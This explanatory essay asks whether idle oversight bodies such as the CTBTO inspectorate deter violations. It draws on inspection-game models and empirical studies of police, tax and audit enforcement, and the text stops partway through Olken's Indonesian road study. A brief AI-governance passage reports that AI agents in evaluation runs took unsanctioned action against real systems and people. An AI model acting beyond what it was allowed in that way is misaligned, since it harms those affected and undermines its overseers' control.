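# Idle oversight bodies: deterrence, readiness and the case for their cost

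## What is an idle oversight body?

An idle oversight body is an organisation with a mandate to inspect, evaluate, investigate or sanction that has little or no such work to do. One example is the inspectorate of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. In October 2026 it gathered about 250 experts in Namibia's Erongo Region for a six-week rehearsal of the search for evidence of a secret nuclear test, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). They cannot carry out a real inspection because the treaty that would authorise one is not in force.

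Oversight bodies check whether other people keep to a rule or meet a standard. Examples include weapons inspectorates, commissions of inquiry, police complaints boards and laboratories that test products for a regulator. Many other organisations, such as lifeboat crews, also spend most of their time waiting, but the people they serve don't try to evade them. The people an oversight body monitors can change what they do because it exists, which makes its quiet years hard to interpret.

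Often one function of an organisation is idle while the rest is busy. The CTBTO's inspectors have nothing to inspect, but the organisation also runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect explosions underground, under water and in the air. CTBTO (2025) counted 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Scientists also use the network's data for earthquake monitoring and tsunami warning.

A standing body has staff and powers before any case arises, whereas an ad hoc body is created for one case. The UN Human Rights Council, for example, created a commission of inquiry on Ukraine on 4 March 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, and the commission delivered its first report that October. That is fairly quick, and the commission cost nothing until it was created. But supporters of an ad hoc body have to win a vote after the event, when the accused party and its allies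 have strong reason to block it. And before the event, a would-be violator faces only some chance that an inspector will be appointed later. A standing body avoids both problems, but it sometimes has nothing to do.

Most standing bodies cannot start work on their own initiative. They need a trigger, meaning the event or request that allows a body to act, together with whoever has the right to make that request. Invocation is the use of a trigger. Under the test-ban treaty, for example, a member state would have to request an inspection, and the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve it.

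### Five reasons for an empty caseload

An oversight body can be short of work for at least five reasons, and from outside they look much the same.

- The people under oversight comply. Andenaes (1952), in *General Prevention*, gives the example of the wartime blackout in an occupied city, where hundreds of thousands of households darkened their windows every night and left a patrol with next to nothing to find.
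- The event has not occurred. An air-accident investigator in a small country can go years without a crash.
- Nobody invokes the body. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which can inquire into alleged war crimes, came into being in 1991 and then waited until 2017 for its first formal activation and until 2024 for its second, as Braverman (2026) recounts.
- Its powers have not begun. The test-ban treaty takes effect only when every state on a list of 44 has ratified it, and nine have yet to do so, among them the United States, Russia and China, according to Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*.
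- Somebody has disabled it. A board may have too few members left for a lawful vote, a government may order the staff to stop, or the money may not come: one UN commission of inquiry owed two extra reports in March 2025, received no advance funds for them in 2024, and had to take another year.

Idleness counts in an oversight body's favor only when it results from compliance or from the absence of the event the body is meant to handle. If people comply, the body may be part of the reason. If the event has not occurred, the body may have had no influence on anything, but its capacity to respond can still be worth having, just as home insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down.

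When a body is idle for one of the other three reasons, its lack of cases is not evidence of how people are behaving. A rough test is whether the caseload would rise if violations or accidents became common. It would for the blackout patrol and the air-accident investigator, but a commission that nobody calls on would have no cases even in a decade of massacres. The same is true of an inspectorate whose treaty is not in force or a board without a quorum. Such a body may still deserve to exist (perhaps the right response is to fix its trigger or fill its vacant seats), but its defenders need an argument that doesn't rely on its lack of cases.

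Andenaes, a professor of criminal law in Oslo, describes a case from post-war Denmark that shows how misleading a small number of cases can be. Danes could travel freely to Sweden, but almost none of them had a lawful way to get Swedish money to spend there. On some days several thousand crossed anyway and came home loaded with goods. The customs officers and police could see what was happening, and they stopped asking where the money had come from. The number of cases brought would have been low on the ferry from Sweden, where nearly everybody had broken the currency rule, just as it would have been in the blacked-out city, where nearly everybody obeyed the blackout.

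Even real compliance is weaker evidence of a body's effect than it looks, because people can comply for reasons that have nothing to do with the body. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, according to an Africanews report from the Namibian exercise. Actual inspections cannot have caused the fall, because the inspectors had no powers in any of those thirty years. The sensor network might have contributed, or the treaty as a statement of what states regard as acceptable, or the moratoria that several nuclear powers declared for themselves. The two totals don't show how much each of these contributed, or what the inspectorate added.

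### What an idle body could be worth

People who defend idle bodies claim three kinds of value for them: deterrence, readiness, and reassurance to parties who would otherwise distrust one another.

Deterrence is the effect of an expected penalty or exposure on people who have not themselves been inspected or punished. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, cited exposure but no penalty when he told reporters at the United Nations in April 2026 that any state that wanted to develop a nuclear weapon would need to test it, and "if they did it will be known to all" (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). That claim is slightly too strong. Floyd told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (roughly, "It worries me when states entertain a return to nuclear testing"), an interview for the Russian newspaper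 Kommersant, that the sensors can detect an explosion anywhere on Earth if it has the force of at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty bans smaller explosions too, and Floyd concedes that the network will never be able to detect explosions of every size.

Readiness is the ability to act competently within a stated time once called on. It is worth nothing if the call never comes and possibly a great deal if it does. Unlike deterrence, it doesn't depend on outsiders knowing or caring that the body exists. It does require the team to be competent, which is why the CTBTO ships about 150 tonnes of equipment to a desert to practise.

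Reassurance is less familiar, and it mainly benefits the parties who keep the rules. Suppose two states would each be content not to test nuclear weapons as long as the other doesn't, but each hears rumours about the other. Without a neutral way to check, a state that has done nothing wrong cannot prove it, and its rival may decide to test just to be safe. The situation in 2026 is close to this. Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests and said he had told the Defense Department to begin testing "on an equal basis", as AP reported. China denies the accusation, and Russia said it would resume testing only if Washington did so first. If the dispute is about explosions too small for the sensors, more sensor data won't settle it. In the interview with Chernenko, Floyd says that confidence below the 500-tonne line has to come from consultation between states,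 confidence-building measures and, in the last resort, inspectors on the ground. That is a reasonable account of what inspections could do, although they can't do it yet.

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission justifies itself mostly by the reassurance it offers. It told a UN meeting that it was "at the disposal of all parties to armed conflicts" to help them return to respect for humanitarian law. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, its inquiries are confidential and are meant to limit and defuse the accusations that warring parties make against each other.

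That confidentiality weakens deterrence. A government may well be readier to let investigators in if the findings stay private, but private findings expose nobody, so other governments have less to fear. The CTBTO has taken the opposite approach. In its announcement of the exercise, Floyd said that an inspection should yield "a clear, shared account for all to see". Anyone who defends a body on all three grounds should therefore have to show that its design serves each of them, because a feature that helps with one can hurt another.

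### General and specific deterrence

Criminal lawyers have long argued about whom a punishment influences. Andenaes (1966), in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment*, separates the effects on the person punished from those on members of society in general. In English, the effects that work through fear are usually called specific deterrence (of those already punished) and general deterrence (of everyone).

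A parking fine does both jobs. In Andenaes's 1952 example, a motorist who pays five dollars for parking illegally is no better a person afterwards, but will probably take more care next time. The law already deterred this motorist a little, as it deters every driver, and now the motorist also knows from experience that it is enforced.

An idle body has punished nobody, or nobody recently, so almost by definition it cannot use specific deterrence. It can influence conduct only through general deterrence, on people who have never met one of its inspectors and cannot judge from experience whether the threat is serious. This is a real handicap, and it means that evidence about repeat offenders, which is a large part of what criminologists have to work with, is of little use for understanding idle bodies.

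Fear is only part of what Andenaes meant by general prevention, his term for the power of criminal law and its enforcement to make citizens law-abiding. He thought punishment could also strengthen people's moral inhibitions and build habits of obedience that no longer depend on the thought of being caught. People obeyed the blackout out of fear at first and later out of habit. Similarly, people may comply today because of habits that an idle body's earlier work helped to form. The body would then deserve some credit for compliance that it no longer actively maintains. But closing it might change nothing for years, and the people who closed it would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it had never mattered.

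### A success that nothing could disprove

The case against idle oversight bodies is that the public cannot tell a valuable one from a useless one if a body can cite its own inactivity as success. Suppose an inspectorate reports a year without violations, and its director tells parliament that deterrence is working. The next year somebody commits a serious violation, and the director tells parliament that the inspectorate needs more staff. If both outcomes count in the inspectorate's favour, no outcome can show that it has failed.

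Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out a strict version of this problem for computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He starts from the set of all systems that will never suffer a bad outcome. A break-in shows that a system is outside this set, but no amount of trouble-free use shows that a system is inside it, because a break-in could still happen. To refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary for security, a critic would have to find a system in the set that lacks the safeguard. Since nobody can establish that a system is in the set, no observation can refute the claim. Herley reports that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and by this logic even that doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one. New attacks, including imagined ones, can therefore be used to justify adding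 a safeguard, but nothing that happens can justify removing one.

Put "an inspectorate" in place of the safeguard and the argument carries over almost unchanged. Ten quiet years without an inspectorate would not refute someone who says that one is necessary, since the violation may just not have happened yet. The critic is in a worse position, because a single violation is enough to refute the claim that everyone is safe without inspectors. (It would not show that inspectors could have prevented the violation, but that is a subtle point to make on the morning after.)

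In principle, a claim of deterrence can be made testable in two ways. The first is to set a time limit, because Herley's proof applies only when the prediction of trouble is open-ended. If the director says that without inspections there will be a violation within five years, the claim can be proved false, although testing it means doing without inspections for five years. The second is to compare how often people break a rule under different conditions. Andenaes thought researchers could learn something from what happens after a change in the law or in the efficiency of the police, though he also thought any conclusion would involve a great deal of guesswork. Illegal parking gives a researcher thousands of decisions a day to count, while nuclear testing gives fewer than a dozen events in thirty years, six of them by North Korea. So the worry that deterrence can't be tested is most serious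 for bodies that guard against rare events, as many idle ones do.

An idle body may still be useful, but its quiet record cannot show whether it is. Andenaes saw that this kind of uncertainty can distort the arguments on both sides. Because nobody can measure general prevention, people can appeal to it as cover for plain resistance to change. Prison doctors and officials, meanwhile, see every day the people whom the threat of punishment failed to stop, and the harm that punishment does to them, but never see the people it did stop. A finance ministry looking at an idle inspectorate is in much the same position, since it sees the budget every year but not any violations the inspectorate prevented.

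### Why AI governance raises the question now

Governments are building bodies to oversee a technology whose worst harms have mostly not happened, and many of these bodies have little power. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Almost every evaluation body they found lacks the power to act on its own findings, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample places a binding evaluation duty on the companies that build the models. Prohibitions mostly concern what people do with an AI system and much less often what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Under these conditions, a quiet enforcement record would be weak evidence that developers are behaving well. There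 are already incidents to investigate. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

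## How can a body that seldom acts change what others do?

People respond to what they expect to happen if they break a rule, and they can expect a body to act even if it has not done so for years. The economics of crime offers the simplest account of when that expectation is strong enough to deter them. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere.

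Suppose a violation is worth b to the violator, the authorities catch a violator with probability p, and a violator they catch loses F. The threat deters someone who cares only about the average result when p × F is greater than b. If b is 1 and F is 10, p has to exceed 10%.

The probability p applies to someone who violates, so it can be high even in a year when nobody does. An idle body might therefore deter violations, because the condition doesn't depend on how many people the authorities have caught. But p may not stay high while the body is idle.

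Becker's argument is even a reason to prefer enforcement that seldom acts. A 1% chance of losing 100 costs a violator the same on average as a 10% chance of losing 10, but the authorities spend much less on police and courts if they catch one violator in a hundred rather than one in ten. If offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is to reduce the chance of punishment towards zero and raise the penalty to compensate. If they dislike risk, the case is stronger, because a small chance of a large loss deters them more than a larger chance of a small one. Becker suggested that this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders so harshly when they caught so few of them.

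People with experience of the courts tended to disagree. Becker quotes Lord Shawness: "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." For that to be true in Becker's model, offenders must like risk, so that a 1% chance of losing 100 worries them less than a 10% chance of losing 10. Two early studies of American felonies that he cites usually found that p had a larger effect than F. F also has a practical limit. At p = 0.1%, the penalty must be over a thousand times the gain to deter, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. An oversight body with a very small p is therefore likely to be a weak deterrent, even if its formal powers are severe.

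### When the inspector is choosing too

Becker's condition treats p as a fixed number. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) argued in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* that this is a serious mistake when p depends on somebody else's choices. Someone without an umbrella can look up the chance of rain before deciding whether to go out, because staying at home won't change it. A driver in a hurry can't treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, because the police decide whether to patrol partly by whether drivers speed. Tsebelis called confusing these two situations the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

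An inspection game is a model in which one side chooses whether to violate a rule and the other chooses whether to pay for an inspection. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), such models grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

In the same example (b = 1, F = 10), an inspection costs the inspector c = 0.2 and always catches a violation, which averts harm worth h = 20. If the inspector always inspects, nobody violates. But then inspecting wastes money, so the inspector stops. Once it stops, people gain by violating, which makes inspecting worthwhile again, so no fixed pair of choices is stable.

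The two sides can settle at a pair of frequencies where neither gains by changing its own. The would-be violator is indifferent between violating and complying when the inspection rate times 10 equals 1, so the inspector inspects b/F, or 10%, of the time. The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the violation rate times 20 equals 0.2, so violations occur on c/h, or 1%, of opportunities.

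If parliament now doubles the penalty to 20, the inspection rate falls to 5% and the violation rate stays at 1%. Tsebelis agrees that a higher penalty may well reduce violations in the short run. But the inspector then finds fewer violations, has less reason to inspect, and cuts back until violating is as tempting as it was before. Tsebelis shows that the same thing happens if the government makes obedience more rewarding instead of raising the penalty.

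In this model, the way to reduce violations is to change the inspector's incentives. Halving the cost of an inspection, c, to 0.1 lowers the violation rate to 0.5%, while the inspection rate stays at 10%. A standing body with staff already on salary and equipment in the warehouse has a low c, because one more inspection costs it little. A body that has to hire a team for every inspection has a high c, and people who know this can violate more often before an inspection becomes worthwhile.

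### Does a bigger penalty really make no difference?

Tsebelis's result depends on the inspector's payoffs staying fixed when the penalty changes, but in some well-known cases the two are linked. In 1997 the treasurer of Munich complained that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models these inspections. The transport authority keeps the fines, so a higher fine gives it more reason to inspect and passengers more reason to pay. In equilibrium, the inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the rate of fare-dodging is the cost of a check divided by the fine. If the fare is 2, a check costs 1 and the fine is 40, the authority checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both rates.

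Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, point out that a tax evader's fine is income for the revenue agency. In the game they analyse, a higher fine reduces both audits and evasion. They also argue that the players' payoffs must be linked in any crime game, even where no money changes hands.

That last step seems too strong. Payoffs are often linked, but a harsher penalty can also leave the enforcer worse off. When an arms-control body exposes a violation, the governments that respond may have to give up trade or risk a confrontation, and a harsher response does them more harm. Suppose this harm reduces the enforcer's gain from catching a violator from 20 to 10. The violation rate in the first example then rises from 1% to 2%. A heavier penalty can therefore reduce violations, leave them unchanged or increase them, depending on who bears the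 burden and who benefits. Anyone proposing tougher sanctions to back an inspectorate that seldom acts should work out which case applies.

Chiarini and Marzano also object that the equilibrium is fragile. If the revenue agency audits at exactly the equilibrium rate, a taxpayer does equally well by paying or evading, and so has no reason to evade at the equilibrium rate. They prefer an interpretation from the game theorist John Harsanyi, in which nobody chooses at random. Each taxpayer and each official has small private reasons to lean one way, and their combined choices look random from outside. This is a more believable account of how people behave, but it changes the arithmetic little, because the frequencies approach those in the original game as the private reasons become very small.

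In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied to critics with two more complex models, one in which neither side knows the other's exact payoffs and another in which both have more than two options. In both models, changing the penalty again changed what the police did but not the level of crime. The evidence he offered in 1989 was less convincing. He quoted as indirect support a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin, which found that research could not confirm that penalties deter crime. But noisy data would lead to the same finding whether or not penalties work.

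### Binding the inspector in advance

The trouble in the inspection game begins when the inspector sees that people are complying and stops looking. The result is quite different if the inspector commits, which means binding itself in advance to inspect or respond so that others can count on it. The mathematician Michael Maschler worked out this idea in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general version. The inspector announces an inspection rate and leaves each decision to a roulette wheel or another random device that outsiders can verify. The other side sees the rate and then chooses whether to comply.

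If the announced inspection rate is just above b/F, every violation has an expected loss, so nobody violates. The inspector keeps inspecting and finds nothing. The table applies this to the same example, and its last column adds the cost of inspections to the harm from missed violations.

| Penalty | Inspector bound in advance? | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspector's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
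| 10 | No | 10% | 1% | 0.200 |
| 20 | No | 5% | 1% | 0.200 |
| 10 | Yes | 11% | 0 | 0.022 |
| 20 | Yes | 5.5% | 0 | 0.011 |

Raising the inspection rate by one percentage point and making it binding cuts the cost by almost nine-tenths. Under a binding rate, doubling the penalty also lets the inspector prevent all violations with half as many inspections, whereas it doesn't benefit an inspector who is free to slack off.

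A bound inspector's record is hard to defend in a budget meeting, though, because each inspection costs 0.2 and finds nothing. A manager might naturally ask why the team can't do half as many. If the manager gets that cut, the rate drops below 10% and violating becomes worthwhile again. Tsebelis describes this temptation in his game: if the police enforce more than the equilibrium rate, the public stops violating, and then the police want to do less. So a promise to inspect is reliable only if it is protected from people who judge inspections by last year's findings. A minimum inspection rate written into law would help, as would a budget that doesn't depend on the number of violations found. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) takes a similar approach to safeguards. The inspector tells the other side its procedures beforehand and, under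 reasonable assumptions, the other side complies.

Inspectors also run out of inspections. Von Stengel's model has a fixed number of them spread over a longer series of periods, and the inspected party can count the visits. In the smallest interesting case, there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspected party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one third. The inspected party then complies in the first period. If the inspector has already used its visit, which happens one time in three, the inspected party violates safely in the second period. Otherwise the visit is certain to come in the second period, so the inspected party complies again and the inspector never catches a violation.

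A clean inspection record is not necessarily proof of compliance. The prospect of an inspection deters people, which suggests a good reason to keep some inspections in reserve. An inspectorate that spends its whole annual budget by October, perhaps to show how busy it is, will be unable to deter anyone in November.

To find nothing, an inspector also needs a test that never raises a false alarm. Another of Avenhaus's models allows for false alarms, which are a burden for both sides to resolve, and lets the inspector choose and announce how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The best choice is the least sensitive test that still makes compliance worthwhile. Everyone then complies, but the inspector still has to deal with an occasional false alarm, so a few recorded cases don't prove that anyone cheated.

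According to Avenhaus, arms-control officials often complain that this kind of analysis treats a state that has ratified a treaty as a potential cheat. He reasonably answers that to show a state will comply, an analyst has to work out what would happen if it didn't, because the bad result of a violation makes compliance stable.

### Patrols and fire alarms

A bound inspector may never find anything, but it isn't idle. It has to keep inspecting 11% of the time, and if it stops, p falls to zero. The same is true of any body that works by patrol, going out to look for violations.

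Oversight can also work like a fire alarm. Tsebelis summarises a 1984 argument by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz that the US Congress can patrol government agencies by actively monitoring them, or it can let citizens and interest groups do the monitoring and step in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress preferred alarms because they cost less. Tsebelis also cites research by Joel Aberbach, which found that alarms did not account for most congressional oversight. The two methods probably mix in practice, but the distinction is useful for understanding idle bodies.

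A body that acts only on a trigger (a complaint, a request from a member state, a reported accident) can deter violations even when it has no cases. If everyone complies, nobody has reason to complain and the body has nothing to act on, but a violation would prompt a complaint. The probability that the body would respond to a violation can therefore be high even though it never acts, whereas a patrol can achieve the same probability only by making visits.

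An alarm also avoids much of the commitment problem. The inspector in the inspection game must decide whether to look before knowing if there is anything to find, and when violations are rare, looking usually isn't worth it. A complainant already knows about the violation. If complaining is worthwhile at that point, the threat to complain is believable without any promise, and a sensible person who expects a complaint will not commit the violation.

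Tsebelis would dispute this. He extends his result to games in which one side moves first. With economic sanctions, for example, a target country decides whether to break a norm, and another country then decides whether to punish it. Extending the result this way seems wrong where the second country can see what the first has done, because it can punish violations and leave compliance alone without guessing or randomising. If the punishment hurts enough and the second country is willing to impose it, the first should comply every time. His result makes sense for hidden violations, where the second mover still has to guess.

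The weakness of alarms is that they depend on people the body doesn't control, who must notice a violation and want to report it. An overcharged customer has a reason to complain, but secretly skipping a safety test may not give anyone a grievance until much later. Patrols are hard to replace for violations of that kind.

### Noticed, invoked and established

For a body that acts only when someone invokes it, the effective probability of sanction (the p in Becker's condition) is d × r × s, where d is the chance that somebody notices the violation, r is the chance that somebody who can invoke the body does so, and s is the chance that the body then establishes what happened.

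Suppose that others notice half of all violations and that the body, once called, proves its case 80% of the time. Suppose also that the gain from a violation is 1 and the penalty is 10. If those who notice call the body one time in ten, the probability of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 4%. The expected penalty is then 0.4, less than the gain, so violating is worthwhile. If they call it half the time, the probability is 20% and the expected penalty is 2, twice the gain, so the same body deters violations. The expected penalty equals the gain when they call the body 25% of the time.

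Because the three chances multiply, a high one can't make up for a very low one. With r at 0.1, perfect sensors and infallible investigators would raise the effective probability only to 10%, which is exactly break-even. The body could buy better laboratories for years without deterring anybody. Yet a technical inspectorate knows how to improve laboratories and sensors, while r depends on the courage, interests and legal standing of outsiders.

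The value of r was probably very low for the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which waited 26 years for its first activation. It is probably also very low for the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have left their right to demand a challenge inspection unused for decades. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, r would be the chance that a justified suspicion leads a state to request an inspection, multiplied by the chance that the Executive Council approves the request. If each chance were one half, r would be 0.25, which is the turning point in the example.

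Violators can influence d, r and s, so estimating these once and treating them as fixed would repeat the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A violator can choose a method that is hard to notice, threaten potential complainants or spend heavily on lawyers. Chiarini and Marzano mention that taxpayers form their own views of how an appeal would go and what discount they could negotiate, both of which reduce the penalty they expect. An estimate based on clumsy violators in the past may be far too high for a careful one.

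*Timely inspection and deterrence* deals with agreements that fail unless inspectors detect a violation within some critical time. If a state needs six months to turn diverted nuclear material into a weapon, an inspectorate that proves the diversion in month eight is too late to stop the weapon from being built. For such agreements, s should count only findings that arrive in time, so it can be much smaller than the body's long-run success rate.

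### Influence that leaves no trace

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described a rule of anticipated reactions, in which people with power often get their way because others guess what they would object to and avoid it. If a minister never vetoes a proposal, a count of vetoes can't show whether the minister is irrelevant or so influential that officials drop every proposal the minister would veto.

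An oversight body can influence companies that anticipate its reactions. A company that expects an investigator to read its internal emails after an accident may hold an extra safety review, and the investigator will never hear about it. This influence is real, but anyone can claim it, and Herley's argument about unfalsifiable safeguards applies in full. A defender of the body should be able to point to evidence of anticipation, such as a plan that a company changed after its lawyers warned of a possible inquiry. If staff in the regulated organisations can't name the body, they are not anticipating its reactions.

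Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory of regulation around the threat of escalating sanctions in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, and most matters end there. It moves up only if the company doesn't cooperate, first to warnings, then to civil penalties, then to criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence.

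Companies take each step more seriously because of the ones above it. A warning letter by itself costs a company almost nothing. But if ignoring it brings a 20% chance of losing a licence worth 100, the expected loss from ignoring it is 20, twice the penalty in the earlier examples. So a power that the regulator almost never uses can support a great deal of routine persuasion. This regulator isn't an idle body, since it often uses the lower steps, and that visible work reminds everyone that the top one exists.

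A body that has only the top of the pyramid is in a worse position. If its one sanction is to shut down a hospital or the sole supplier of electricity, using it would hurt the public as well as the offender, so people will suspect, often correctly, that the body would look for any excuse not to act. In the formula, r and s shrink because the penalty is so large. A smaller sanction can deter more if the body would certainly use it.

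### Where deterrence runs out

A body that seldom acts influences others through what they believe, and those beliefs need some support. Chiarini and Marzano conclude from Italy's experience with tax evasion that tough sentences deter only if punishment is certain and the government can enforce it. The common view that fear of an unused power fades is roughly right, but two quite different things can cause it to fade.

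Suppose companies are 90% confident that a regulator works, meaning that it would sanction a fifth of all violations, and think there is a 10% chance that it would never sanction anyone. They then put the chance that a violation will be sanctioned at 18%, above the 10% needed to deter them. One violation that everybody sees and nobody punishes changes this estimate very little, since even a working regulator leaves most violations unpunished. But after ten in a row, a company that updates its beliefs correctly will put the chance just below 10%, and violating becomes worthwhile.

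In principle, ten years without any violations damage an oversight body much less than one violation that it visibly ignores. A perfectly rational observer would learn nothing from those ten years. But real people forget and retire, and new companies enter the industry without ever knowing about the original threat. People may also reasonably wonder whether investigators who have had no cases for a decade still know how to investigate. Field studies are needed to measure how quickly these changes weaken deterrence.

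Because nobody chooses to have an accident, the threat of a penalty can prevent accidents only by making people take more precautions. Avenhaus gives the example of a passenger who has bought a monthly ticket but left it at home. No fine, however large, would have stopped the passenger from travelling without the ticket that morning, but a fine might make them check more carefully next time.

The threat of a penalty after an accident can have little effect on precautions. Suppose a safety measure costs a company 1 and lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points. If every accident brings a penalty of 10, the measure saves the company only 0.2 in expected penalties, so the company skips it. The penalty would have to exceed 50 to make the measure worthwhile. An inspector who checks for the measure directly can get the company to adopt it with a much smaller penalty, but has to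 go out and look. Readiness is therefore usually a better argument than deterrence for funding a body that waits for accidents.

People who don't know that the body exists expect no penalty from it, whatever its powers. This is a small problem if the body oversees a dozen large firms with legal departments, but a serious one if it oversees thousands of small workshops or amateurs. Publicizing the body can deter these people more than increasing the penalty.

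Others know about it and don't care. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may value a forbidden weapon more than anything sanctions could take away, and a company weeks from bankruptcy has little left to lose. If the benefit of violating (b) is greater than the penalty (F), even certain detection won't deter. Tsebelis notes that, with economic sanctions, the target country then violates all the time and nobody imposes a penalty, because a penalty would change nothing.

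## What does the evidence say about oversight that deters without acting?

Nobody has run anything like the ideal experiment, which would give half of a few hundred industries an inspectorate that never acts and compare violations in the two halves over twenty years. Researchers have instead studied what happened when something changed how closely police forces, tax agencies and auditors were watching. These bodies are busy, but some of the studies separate the effect of the threat of enforcement, which is all an idle body has, from the effect of enforcement itself.

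### Taking the police away

The crudest way to test whether a standing force deters anyone is to remove it, as the German occupiers of Denmark did in September 1944 when they arrested the Danish police. For the rest of the occupation, an improvised, unarmed watch corps patrolled the streets but could do little unless it caught somebody in the act. Andenaes reports that Copenhagen had about ten robberies a year in 1939, about ten a month in 1943, and more than a hundred a month after the arrests. Thefts reported to insurance companies rose at least tenfold. The courts gave much heavier sentences to the few thieves who reached them, but this didn't make up for the low chance of being caught.

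Fraud and embezzlement, however, don't seem to have risen much. A victim who discovers an embezzlement usually knows who did it, so the lack of detectives mattered less. This contrast is the most convincing evidence that the lack of detectives affected crime, because hunger and general lawlessness should have pushed up fraud as well as robbery.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Robbery had already increased about twelvefold before the police were removed, and some of the later rise may have continued that trend. The insurance figures may also include more false claims, since a burglary is easier to invent when no police will investigate.

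DeAngelo and Hansen (2014), in *Life and Death in the Fast Lane*, studied a partial removal of police in peacetime. In February 2003 Oregon laid off 35% of its highway troopers, purely to save money. Speeding tickets fell sharply, but fewer troopers write fewer tickets however people drive, so deaths are a better measure. *The Effect of Police Enforcement on Roadway Safety*, the State of Oregon's summary of the research, puts the rise in highway deaths at 12–14% compared with neighbouring Washington and Idaho. On dry roads outside city limits, the rise was 19–26%.

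However, the overall rise was only 5–6% when compared with the rest of the United States. The estimate comes from one layoff in one state, so it depends heavily on which other states are used to represent Oregon without the layoff. DeAngelo and Hansen also chose comparison states by a data-driven method and found similar effects, which gives the result some support. Troopers also assist at crashes, so slower help might have caused some of the extra deaths. But average speeds rose after the layoff too, so drivers were probably responding to the missing patrols.

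The summary also estimates that Oregon would have had 2,302 fewer road deaths between 1979 and 2005 if it had kept as many police as it had in 1979. This estimate is much less reliable, because drivers who adjust to a sudden, well-publicised layoff may not react the same way to a force that shrinks slowly over 26 years.

Both cases are good evidence that people notice when a visible force shrinks or disappears. They offer weaker support for keeping an idle inspectorate, because Oregon's drivers recognized patrol cars on the shoulder and could see that there were fewer of them. If a government closes an inspectorate that nobody has ever met, people may not notice.

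### A warning letter

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment by the Danish tax agency that came closer to testing the effect of a threat alone. The agency took a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers, thoroughly audited a random half of them in the first year and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said there was an even chance of one.

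People who received a letter reported more of the income that only they could report, and the response was larger when the letter said an audit was certain. The letters had no effect on income that employers and banks report directly to the agency. Hardly anyone was cheating on that income, since a false figure would conflict with the one the agency already had. So a threat of inspection seems to add most where the authorities rely on people to report their own information.

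This is encouraging for a body with no cases, because the letter changed what people did before any auditor opened their files. But the letter came from an agency that every Danish taxpayer deals with every year, and that had just audited half of the people in the sample. People might well ignore a similar letter from a commission they had never heard of. The experiment also covered only one round of letters, so it can't show how people would respond to repeated warnings that led to nothing.

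A Brazilian experiment used the same idea on local governments. In May 2009 the federal comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen by lot, a year later. This temporarily raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig's study found that the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%, according to the summary in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016). The municipalities had good reason to believe the announcement, because the office had been auditing places like them for six years.

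### Roads in Java

The most informative experiment on announced inspections, described in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), took place in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. A village project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials learned before building began that the government would certainly audit their project and that the auditors would read out the results at a public meeting.

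Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the auditors. His engineers dug holes in the finished roads to see how much sand, rock and gravel had gone in, and asked suppliers and workers about prices and wages. They compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts. Some material is lost on any building site, so he also built four short roads to find out how much goes missing when nobody steals.

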